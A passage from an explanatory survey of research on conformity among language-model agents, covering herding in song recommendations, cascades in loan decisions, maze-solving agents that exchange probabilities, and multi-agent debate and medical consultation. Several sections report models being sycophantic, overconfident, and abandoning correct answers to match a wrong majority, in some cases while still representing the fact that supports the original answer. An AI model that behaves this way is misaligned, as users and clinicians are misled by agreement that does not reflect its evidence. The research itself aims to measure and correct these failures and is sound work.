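Human choices moved back towards the independent ranking as the experiment went on. The correlation with that ranking rose between the first and second halves in 15 of the 16 human worlds. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a longer experiment might have shown a recovery.

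#### What the songs can and cannot tell us

The independent world shows what a model's agents prefer when they can't see the counts. Because there is no right answer about which song is best, moving away from those preferences is not a mistake in the way that choosing the worse restaurant is. Following the counts may even be sensible at first, since a title gives little information about a song and earlier agents have read the lyrics. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained.

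A recommendation from another copy of the same model is also weaker evidence than one from a separate person, because the copies are likely to share quirks. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents allowed for this. The researchers could read the reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned popularity in every record.

The comparison with people is loose. The people heard real recordings by unknown bands, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read the lyrics of exactly four songs and recommended them or not. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matching experiment with people. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when no counts were shown, and most of the models did not, so the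 strong-influence results may exaggerate how much people cared about popularity.

How much a model follows others can also depend on details that one experiment does not vary, such as how many others it sees. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told a small model to maximise engagement and asked whether it would share political posts. It shared a post at most 1% of the time when two of the ten accounts it followed had done so, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. If models respond to songs in the same way, an early lead could become more persuasive as the counts grow, even if the leading song's share of the total stays the same.

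### Whether more capable models copy less

In the song experiment, more capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the 13 models by an index that combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other tasks. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Higher-scoring models were also less unpredictable relative to their own independent worlds.

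The benefit might come from reasoning before answering rather than from capability itself, since the reasoning models scored 32 on average and the others 11. Within the Gemma 3 family, size alone did not reliably help. Under strong influence, the correlation with independent choices was 0.12 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.43 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.18 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

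Reasoning models may also have had stronger preferences. Their independent recommendations were concentrated on fewer songs, so the early leaders in each world were probably more often songs they would have recommended anyway. This would reduce divergence between worlds even if the counts influenced them just as much.

#### Larger models that approve loans

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion in their May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They had language models decide 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents running on the same model took the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. They decided in sequence, and each saw the earlier agents' decisions and reasons.

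With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of them. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make cascades worse.

However, agents can agree without copying each other. Four careful loan officers might each approve an obviously good application on their own. To measure copying, we need to know what each agent would have decided alone, which the independent world in the song experiment provides.

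Changing the agents' order gives some indirect evidence of copying. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order. At least a fifth of the applications must therefore have received different decisions in different orders. Since the agents almost always agreed within each order, the same roles must have approved these applications in one order and rejected them in another. So the large model's agents copied in a substantial number of cases, though the other agreements could reflect shared judgement.

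In the same test, changing the order moved the small model's approval rate by 59 percentage points, but the two large models' rates by only about 21. Bajaj and colleagues nevertheless write that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale. Another passage in their paper gives the small model's range as 67% to above 95%, which is inconsistent with the 59-point figure and would make the gap between the small and large models much smaller.

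The two papers therefore don't directly contradict each other. One measures how far a population moves from its independent choices, and the other mainly measures how often agents in a chain agree. The models also differ: much of the improvement in the song experiment comes from reasoning models, while the loan experiment used older Llama and Qwen models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. A large model could make better decisions when it goes first and still be less likely to challenge an earlier agent's bad decision, especially if that agent gives a well-written reason.

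#### Knowing the answer matters more than size

Other experiments suggest that whether a model defers to others depends mainly on whether it can answer the particular question. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, first asked 23 models questions on their own, then told them that four other models had all given the same answer, which was wrong. On a broad multiple-choice test, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers for the group's answer. On a test of obscure facts, which are hard to check by thinking, they abandoned 71%.

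On the multiple-choice test, more accurate models gave way less often (a correlation of −0.64), but the number of parameters a model used for each answer had almost no correlation with how often it gave way (+0.01). The relationship with accuracy was much stronger across the test's 57 subjects, with a correlation of −0.92 between the models' average accuracy in a subject and how often they gave way in it.

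Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, reached a similar conclusion with 12 models. A model's size strongly predicted which tasks it could solve, but did not significantly predict how often it followed a unanimous wrong majority. A model that almost never conformed on a task it could solve might conform over 60% of the time on one it couldn't. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of size, and its estimate points towards larger models conforming less.

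*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested models in social scenarios, where there was no problem to solve, and found no clear relationship between capability and conformity. The least capable model, GPT-4o mini, conformed least, at 64%, compared with 79% for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet GPT-4o mini was among the models that moved furthest from their independent choices in the song experiment, so a model that conforms less than others in one setting may conform more in another.

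Resisting the group can also mean rejecting correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo found that after getting a question wrong, more accurate models were less likely to accept a correct answer from the group. Most instructions meant to stop models from copying mistakes also made them reject more corrections. The exception was an instruction to work through the question before answering, in subjects where the model could usually derive the answer. With that instruction, the model kept 7 percentage points more of its correct answers when the group was wrong and accepted 10 points more corrections when the group was right.

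## Two AI agents that each see part of a maze

Two coding agents reading different files each know things the other doesn't, and they may be unable to pass on everything they have read. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested what such agents should tell each other. The experiment is close to the situation in the agreement theorems, because two agents with different evidence exchange short messages about a question. The experimenters can also check the answer to that question.

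The task comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two language models receive maps of the same maze, a 6 × 6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. Each map hides half the cells, but together the two maps show the whole maze. The models must agree on a route to the goal, and they can talk in any way they like. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone.

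Some pairs failed because they misunderstood each other. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The mix-up was hard to notice because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order.

Shi and colleagues mostly replaced free conversation with short messages about the next move, which can be down, right, up or left. The agents take turns speaking for four rounds before each move. In one version, each message names the move the speaker thinks is best, and in the other it gives a probability for each of the four moves. The pair then makes the move the last speaker favours, and a single wrong move ends the attempt.

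### Choices and probabilities as messages

A simple model, which Shi and colleagues call chained parity, shows why the type of message can matter. Alice and Bob have to answer yes or no. Their evidence is three fair coin tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each recorded as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third tosses, and Bob sees the second. The probability that yes is the right answer is

0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

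Each term after the first is the previous product multiplied by one more toss. The model is meant to resemble reasoning in which every step builds on the last.

Suppose b₁ is +1 and the agents exchange probabilities. Alice starts at 70%, because the second and third terms depend on Bob's toss and are as likely to be negative as positive. Bob can work out b₁ from her number. He says 85% if his toss is +1 and 55% if it is −1, so Alice learns his toss and can then add the third term.

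| b₂ | b₃ | Alice | Bob | Alice again | Better answer on pooled evidence | Answer if they exchange only choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 70% | 85% | 95% | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 70% | 85% | 75% | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 70% | 55% | 45% | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 70% | 55% | 65% | yes | yes |

If b₁ is −1, every probability becomes 100% minus the figure shown, and yes and no change places.

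Alice's last number is always the probability that the pooled evidence supports. Shi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of tosses, with each message adding one toss, provided that different results so far always lead to different numbers. In the three-toss case, the average squared error exceeds that of the pooled opinion by 0.0325 after the first message and 0.01 after the second, and equals it after the third.

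If the agents exchange only their choices, Alice first says yes. Bob says yes whether his toss puts him at 85% or 55%, so Alice learns nothing about it. Her third toss is useless unless she knows his, so she stays at 70% and says yes again. However long they continue, they repeat the answer that the first toss favours. In the restaurant queue, diners in a cascade likewise made the same choice whatever their private tips were.

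The agents therefore settle on the worse answer in a quarter of cases. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because in those cases the pooled evidence favours the other answer by just 55% to 45%. Overall, they are right 70% of the time if they exchange choices and 72.5% of the time if they exchange probabilities. The result also requires the first toss to have more weight than the second. If Bob's toss mattered more, he would sometimes contradict Alice, and his choice would reveal what he had seen.

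Bob can't learn anything from his toss until he knows Alice's first one, so their evidence is complementary, like Ida's and Max's numbers. Ida and Max learned nothing by exchanging probabilities, but Alice and Bob can make progress because the first toss is informative by itself. If the first toss had zero weight, Alice would start at 50% whatever she saw, and they would make no progress.

Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, on a version with 30 tosses in which the first three had most of the weight. Over five rounds, the networks that exchanged probabilities reduced their error as the theory predicts, while those that exchanged choices stalled.

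### When the reported probabilities are biased

Alice can infer Bob's toss only if she interprets his number correctly. Language models often state too much confidence, and they can also be sycophantic, leaning towards whatever the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues represent both biases with one formula:

report = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

Here p is the speaker's real probability and q is the partner's last report. An accurate speaker has c = 1 and λ = 0. The speaker is overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive λ shifts the report in the direction the partner favoured.

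With the weights above, Bob's two possible numbers are 30 points apart, so his bias can distort his answer a good deal before Alice misreads it. If his toss instead has a weight of only 0.05, he should say 75% or 65% after Alice says 70%. Alice doesn't know about his bias, so she assumes he meant whichever of those two numbers is closer to what he says.

| How Bob reports | If his toss is +1 | If his toss is −1 | What Alice infers |
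|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately (c = 1, λ = 0) | 75% | 65% | the correct toss |
| Overconfidently (c = 1.5, λ = 0) | 87.5% | 72.5% | +1 both times |
| Leaning Alice's way (c = 1, λ = 0.4) | 83% | 73% | +1 both times |
| Averaging with Alice (c = 0.6, λ = 0.4) | 73% | 67% | the correct toss |

In the second and third rows, Alice gets Bob's toss wrong half the time, and the mistake carries over to the third term. In the third row, Bob has in effect counted her evidence twice, because his real probability already accounts for her 70%. If he moves only part of the way from his number to hers, as in the last row, his report stays on the correct side of 70%, so she can still work out his toss.

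If Alice knew c and λ, she could rearrange the formula to recover his real probability:

p = ½ + [(report − ½) − λ(q − ½)] / c

In the third row, for example, a report of 73% after her own 70% becomes 65%. Shi and colleagues' repair doesn't require knowing the two numbers. They train a small network on past conversations for which they know the right answers. The network takes each raw report together with the partner's last message, and learns how often the answer is right for each combination. With enough data, it outputs p.

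Correcting each report by itself is enough to remove overconfidence or underconfidence. To remove the lean towards the partner, the network also needs the partner's message, because the size of the lean depends on that message. No correction can restore information that a report has lost. If Bob rounded both 65% and 75% to 70%, nobody could tell from his report which he had meant.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

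The corrected reports meet a condition that Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, call conversation calibration. The condition requires each agent to be calibrated separately for every number her partner might just have given:

P(claim | partner last said q, agent now says p) = p

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program discuss how likely each of many patients is to be sick. Among the patients for whom the program said 50% and the doctor replied 80%, 80% must turn out to be sick, and the doctor's reply must match the actual rate for every other pair of numbers too. Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition, but much less capable reasoners can also meet it. The agents don't need a common prior or to draw every possible conclusion from the earlier messages.

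Collina and colleagues prove that two agents who both meet the condition come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages in all but a fraction δ of cases. Aaronson proved the same limit for perfect Bayesians. Their proof also relies on squared error. If the program gives each of 100 patients a 50% chance of being sick, the doctor replies with 80%, and 80 of them are sick, the program's average squared error is 0.25 and the doctor's is 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the square of 0.3, the gap between their forecasts. Each round of messages therefore either brings many of the remaining conversations to agreement or makes the forecasts substantially more accurate. Because squared error can't fall below zero, the forecasts can improve this much only a limited number of times.

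The paper also gives an efficient method for turning any predictor into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever its partner is. The method needs a long series of cases in which both agents eventually learn the outcome. The number of cases required for fast agreement grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, ignoring constants. Aaronson's simulation needed far more samples, a number exponential in the same quantity.

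The guarantee applies to the whole series, so any particular conversation may still end badly. Collina and colleagues show that it also holds for a single conversation, with probability 1 − δ, if both agents are Bayesians with the same correct prior.

#### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Conversation calibration makes the agents' forecasts more accurate than their initial ones, but the forecasts may still differ from what the pooled evidence supports. Collina and colleagues show that suitably calibrated agents can also agree by exchanging only recommended actions, within about 1/(εδ) messages. When Alice and Bob exchange their choices, they agree at the second message, but in a quarter of cases they agree on the worse answer.

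Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, construct much worse cases. In a problem that the agents could solve by exchanging 10 bits, they may immediately agree on an action whose average reward is only about 0.03 out of a possible 1. If each agent has a million possible observations, it can take on the order of a million rounds to reach the point where further exchanges would never change the agreed action, even though an agent could describe its observation completely in 20 bits.

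*Collaborative Prediction* closes part of this gap by requiring more of each agent. For every combination of her partner's last forecast and her own, an agent's forecasts must be at least as accurate as any rule from a chosen class that uses only her evidence. The final forecasts are then about as accurate as the best rule from another class that uses both agents' evidence, provided the classes satisfy a "weak learning" condition. This condition is that whenever a rule using both agents' evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one agent's evidence does too.

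Linear rules, which add up a weighted score for each piece of evidence, satisfy the condition. The final forecasts are therefore at least about as good as the best linear rule on the pooled evidence, however the two agents' evidence is related. But the best linear rule may be poor. In chained parity, it uses only the first toss and gives yes a probability of 70% or 30%. Alice and Bob learn no more than this by exchanging choices. Mazes may be similarly difficult, because a route is open only if every cell along it is open, so the importance of one cell depends on the others.

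Later work changes how the agents communicate. Bedaywi and colleagues search directly for a short exchange that leads to good decisions, whether or not the agents end up agreeing. Their algorithm finds one efficiently whenever a very short one exists, but it requires the probability of each combination of observations, which Collina and colleagues' agents do not need. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), each agent in a network learns a single prediction rule and passes its predictions on, so no pair has to hold a long conversation.

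### Mazes with trained networks

Shi and colleagues first trained small transformers on two million examples to choose the next move in a maze with one correct route. They trained a new network for each of the four rounds, so later networks could benefit from earlier ones only through their messages. The share of mazes solved rose with every round when the networks exchanged probabilities, but it stagnated and was lower overall when they exchanged choices.

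One difficult move shows how the probabilities helped. The correct move was down.

| Round | Speaker | Probability of down | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first agent | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | second agent | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | first agent | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | second agent | 99.1% | 0.9% |

If the first agent had sent only its choice, "right", its partner would not have known that down was a close second. Most moves in this maze were easier and needed only two rounds, because one of the agents could tell exactly where to go.

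The researchers then distorted the probabilities using the formula for biased reports. With distorted confidence, the networks solved fewer mazes in later rounds than in earlier ones, whether or not they also leaned towards their partner's last report. When only confidence was distorted, correcting each report by itself recovered much of the loss, although small errors still built up over the conversation. When both biases were present, a correction that also used the partner's last report recovered nearly all of the loss. Since the researchers had added these biases themselves, the results show that the correction works on the type of error it was designed for, but not whether it works on the errors that language models make on their own.

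### Mazes with language models

Shi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, without training them on mazes. Two copies of each model attempted 30 mazes ten times each. Asking for probabilities instead of a move did not help GPT-5 or either version of GPT-5.4, and sometimes made their results worse. It helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly.

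The researchers next trained a correction for each model on 100 other mazes. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities led to at least twice as many solved mazes as the raw ones for all four models. The probabilities also became better calibrated. A route from the top left corner to the bottom right takes at least ten moves, so a modest improvement in each move can greatly improve the chance of solving the maze. If a pair's chance of choosing correctly rose from 80% to 86% for each of ten independent moves, its chance of solving the maze would double from 11% to 22%.

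Some of this improvement had little to do with pooling evidence. Because of where the start and goal were, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained correction. The agents that exchanged choices had no such correction, so comparing them with the corrected agents exaggerates the benefit of sending probabilities. The GPT-5 results are better evidence for the theory, since the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds.

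Another way to get probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and count its answers. If seven of the answers are "down", the message gives "down" a probability of 70%. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the trained correction did, but it required ten responses for every message. Repeated sampling did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were badly overconfident except when all ten were the same.

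Even with corrected probabilities, the language models solved far fewer mazes than the small transformers trained for the task. The correction is based only on the messages, so it can't supply facts about a particular maze that the agents failed to pass on. The models may also have used the probabilities poorly.

Longer messages did not fix this problem. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent their full written responses instead, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% by itself when it could see the whole map. This doesn't show that free conversation is always worse, because both models were small, each agent saw only its partner's latest response, and the agents had instructions to hurry.

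In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the agents could see the whole conversation and had up to 50 turns. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, confirming the starting position and asking for the cells it couldn't see, whereas GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant. Pairs of o3 agents did far better than pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents, even though both models could solve mazes alone. Having a stronger model open the conversation before a weaker one took over closed much of the performance gap between working alone and working together.

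## Three AI agents that discuss a question and vote again

The agents in the maze had different maps, so each could tell its partner something new. In many other systems, every agent sees the same question. The agents are often copies of one language model, and their answers differ only because of random sampling or because they play different roles. They have no private evidence to pool, but one agent may notice a mistake in another's reasoning, so developers hope that discussion will improve the answers. Users may take a unanimous answer as a sign that it is reliable.

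### Medical questions before and after a consultation

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on multiple-choice medical exam questions, 1,272 in English from MedQA-USMLE and 2,000 in Vietnamese from VM14K. The experiment used three models that anyone can download.

For each question, the model first names three relevant medical specialties. Three agents take these roles, analyse the question separately and vote. A coordinator summarises their analyses in a report of three to five sentences. Each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then votes again. Finally, the model chooses one answer based on the three revised positions.

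The consultation hardly affected accuracy. For every model and both sets of questions, the share of correct final answers was within 1.2 percentage points of the share that a majority vote before the consultation would have produced. However, the agents agreed much more often after consulting, and their unanimous answers became less accurate. The table shows the results for the English questions.

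| Model | Unanimous before | Unanimous after | Right when unanimous before | Right when unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 84% | 80% | 71% |

A hospital might use the agents' agreement to decide which answers a clinician should check. Nguyen and colleagues used a score called AUROC to measure how well this would work. It is the chance that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen question the system got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right, counting a tie as half. A score of 100 means they always agreed less on the question the system got wrong, and 50 is no better than tossing a coin.

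Across the three models and two sets of questions, the AUROC was 62–69 for the first votes and 54–57 for the second, where most of the comparisons had become ties. With Qwen3-32B on the English questions, all three agents ended up agreeing on about 98% of the right answers and about 90% of the wrong ones.

If the hospital checked none of this model's answers, 16.7% would be wrong. If it sent a clinician the 20% of questions on which the agents agreed least in their first votes, the error rate among the remaining answers would fall to 10.2%. Choosing the 20% by the second votes instead would reduce it only to 15.5%.

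### How unanimity lost its value

Someone who sees only a unanimous vote after the consultation can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start or one of them changed its vote to match the others. On the English questions, unanimous final votes were correct 81–94% of the time if the first votes had also been unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time if the agents had first split two to one. On the Vietnamese questions, the figures were 67–80% and 42–51%.

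An agent that disagreed with the other two adopted their answer almost as often when it was right (59–72% of cases) as when it was wrong (63–78%).

Suppose the agents split two to one on 100 questions, and the majority is right on 60 of them. If 70% of the dissenters switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it is right, the agents become unanimous on 42 questions where the majority is right and 28 where it is wrong. The majority is still right on 60% of these 70 questions, but they now look as certain as those on which all three agents agreed from the start.

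Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to check whether this explained the fall in AUROC. When simulated dissenters were equally likely to give way whether right or wrong, the AUROC was 54–57, similar to the experiment's. When only wrong dissenters gave way, the agents were unanimous about as often, but the AUROC was 61–68. More agreement would therefore have done little harm if the agents who were right had kept their answers.

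Letting the agents read each other's full analyses instead of a short report didn't solve the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, the AUROC still fell from 63 to 55. Using three different models didn't solve it either. Before the consultation, these models were unanimous on 40% of the Vietnamese questions, and 86% of their unanimous answers were right. Afterward, they were unanimous on 79%, and 74% of those answers were right. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, which changed its votes much more often than the others.

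The experiment had only one round of consultation, and the models answered without a separate reasoning stage. Stronger models might abandon correct answers less often, since more accurate models tended to resist wrong majorities in the conformity experiments.

### Discussion compared with solitary reflection

Agents that discuss a question also get more time to think about it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking. They had three copies of a model answer each question and then revise their answers over three rounds. Each agent saw the others' latest responses in the debate condition and only its own in the reflection condition. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, ethics and safety.

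The researchers also tested whether agents changed their answers by reasoning or had settled on a new answer before they began to reason. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The second and third columns of the table show how often this immediate answer matched the one the agent gave after reasoning.

| Model | New answer already chosen, debate | New answer already chosen, reflection | Accuracy gain from debate over the first vote | Increase in unanimous wrong answers from debate over reflection |
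|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 35% | 0.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 13% | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |

About half or more of the agents that changed their answers in a debate would have given the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Their written reasoning may therefore have justified a choice they had already made. But that choice may not have been firm, because the difference between debate and reflection almost disappeared when the researchers gave Qwen reasoning about an unrelated question before it answered. The comparison also leaves out agents that were inclined to switch but reasoned their way back to their original answer.

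The accuracy gains were small, and Llama's could easily have been due to chance. Only Llama was clearly more accurate after debate than after reflection, partly because it became less accurate when it reflected alone. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection for all three models.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth. If ρ is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is, the number is

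3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents are equivalent to three independent voters when their errors are independent, and to one when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where they initially disagreed, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters after 12 rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 after 12 rounds of reflection.

A debate can go well and still produce a low number. After Dr Ames and Dr Boyd exchange opinions, they too are right or wrong together, but their shared opinion takes both tests into account. So we have to compare the correlation with the gain in accuracy. In these debates, the agents' answers became almost perfectly correlated, but the accuracy of their majority answer improved by about one point at most, so their agreement mostly didn't come from correcting each other's mistakes.

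### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for small gains like these. In its model, each agent has points for each possible answer, and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's points. Each agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it.

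Suppose three agents each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Agents that give the right answer | Probability | New points, right to wrong | New chance that each agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 to 4 | 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 to 5 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 to 6 | 53.8% |
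| 0 | 6.4% | 6 to 7 | 46.2% |

The agents may become more or less accurate, but the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is still 60%. In general, suppose an agent has s points, a share p of them for the right answer, and reads n answers that are each right with probability p. The expected new share is

(sp + np) / (s + n) = p

The same calculation applies in every later round, so the expected share of correct answers never changes. A process with this property is called a martingale.

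The theorem requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents whose answers it reads. This requirement is met if the agents are identical at the start and all read each other's answers, but it can fail if each agent reads only some of the others. If the agents start with different opinions, individual agents can become more or less accurate, but under certain conditions their combined accuracy stays the same on average.

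A more questionable assumption is that the agents only count answers. Each answer earns one point, whether right or wrong, however good the argument for it. People who expect debate to work usually think good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, but the theorem assumes they aren't. Arguments did matter in the experiments by Batra and colleagues. With Qwen, reading a peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied the odds of adopting that answer by about 3.7, while reading the answer alone multiplied them by about 1.8. But persuasive reasoning improves accuracy only if it tends to be correct.

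Voting can improve accuracy even when debate doesn't. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. In the example above, one round of debate before the vote would reduce this to 64.6%, because the agents would then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting alone on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72% accuracy, the best form of debate 74%, and a vote without debate 77%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Individual agents' accuracy mostly stayed about the same from round to round, as the theory predicts, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

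Some earlier evidence for debate may have come from errors in marking. When Choi and colleagues used an earlier paper's method to extract answers from the models' responses, debate beat voting by 75% to 67% on school mathematics problems. When they asked the models for answers in a fixed format that software could read reliably, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%.

### Whether agents that yield change their minds

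An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have been persuaded, or it may be repeating the answer without believing it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for evidence of this inside the models. In their example, an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", it needs to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody mentions. Several scripted peers then all answer "Rome". If the agent changes its answer to "Rome", the question is whether the model still represents Spain internally.

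To find out, the researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which uses a model's internal activity to estimate which words it is disposed to produce. They measured how often the unstated fact ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments, and subtracted how often an unrelated place did. A score of 1 would mean the fact always ranked that high and the unrelated place never did. The table gives average scores for agents that gave in to three peers on questions about landmarks, people and universities.

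| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Score | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that gave in therefore still represented a fact that supported their original answer. They did so even when they couldn't see that answer, so they must have been able to work the fact out again from the question. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B far more likely to give in, so agents' agreement can depend on whether they see their earlier answers.

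Ni and Zou point out that a model can represent a fact without believing the answer that follows from it. To test whether the fact could still influence the answer, they artificially strengthened its representation. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened the representation of an unrelated place instead. It had no clear effect on the other two models.

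A low score doesn't show that an agent has been persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer whatever they believed, the score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero for the other three models.

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that may be wrong about what their peers think. Four agents each decided privately whether to approve a case, reject it or send it for review. They then read comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision. Each agent then made a public decision and guessed what the others had privately decided. In other versions, the comments were neutral or made explicit recommendations, or the agents saw each other's actual private decisions. The table shows how often three of the nine models chose correctly.

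| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Hints | Explicit recommendations | Peers' private decisions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78% | 80% | 62% | 70% | 78% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77% | 73% | 29% | 26% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 60% | 35% | 56% |

The hints made all nine models less accurate. In 47% of cases with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was right in public. The agents guessed wrong about the majority of their peers 56–77% of the time, depending on the model. Seeing the actual private decisions restored most models to roughly their original accuracy. Llama was an exception. Neutral comments reduced its accuracy about as much as hints did, so its errors may have had little to do with social pressure.

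These results don't show that the agents were hiding their real opinions. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recorded private decisions only before the agents read the comments, so the comments may have persuaded them. The researchers wrote the comments to suggest the wrong decision, so an agent that took them at face value would also misjudge its peers. And the three private decisions are useful evidence about the case itself, so an agent's recovery after seeing them doesn't prove that its original error came from misjudging the others.

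The two experiments show that an agent's public answer can differ from what it would say alone, and that a model can still represent a reason for an answer it has abandoned. They don't show how often agents privately reject the answers they give. Even if researchers could read agents' hidden opinions, the group's decisions might not improve. When Ni and Zou let agents debate freely, votes based on the models' internal activity were slightly less accurate after one round than votes based on their stated answers.

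### When discussion can help

In the points model, debate improves accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. If the three agents in the example gave two points to each right answer and one to each wrong answer, their average chance of being right would rise from 60% to 64.4% in one round. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which agents that found the right answer never changed it. This raised the group's accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% after five rounds, but only someone who already knew the answers could use such a rule.

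In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose using confidence instead. They train agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, rewarding high ratings for correct answers and low ratings for incorrect ones. They also train the agents to use each other's ratings when revising their answers. As in the maze experiments, the agents exchange more than their choices, and the ratings are useful only if they are reasonably well calibrated.

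The method also starts the debate with more varied answers, so that the right one is more likely to come up. The system samples extra answers and selects a set containing as many different ones as possible. With these changes, the method beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions.

However, choosing varied answers can erase a strong majority. If a model answers A eight times out of ten, B once and C once, three agents selected for variety would start with one answer each. The proof that variety helps assumes that having more distinct answers never makes success less likely, which may not be true for easy questions. Zhu and colleagues found that debate worked better on harder sets of questions, where the answers already varied more.

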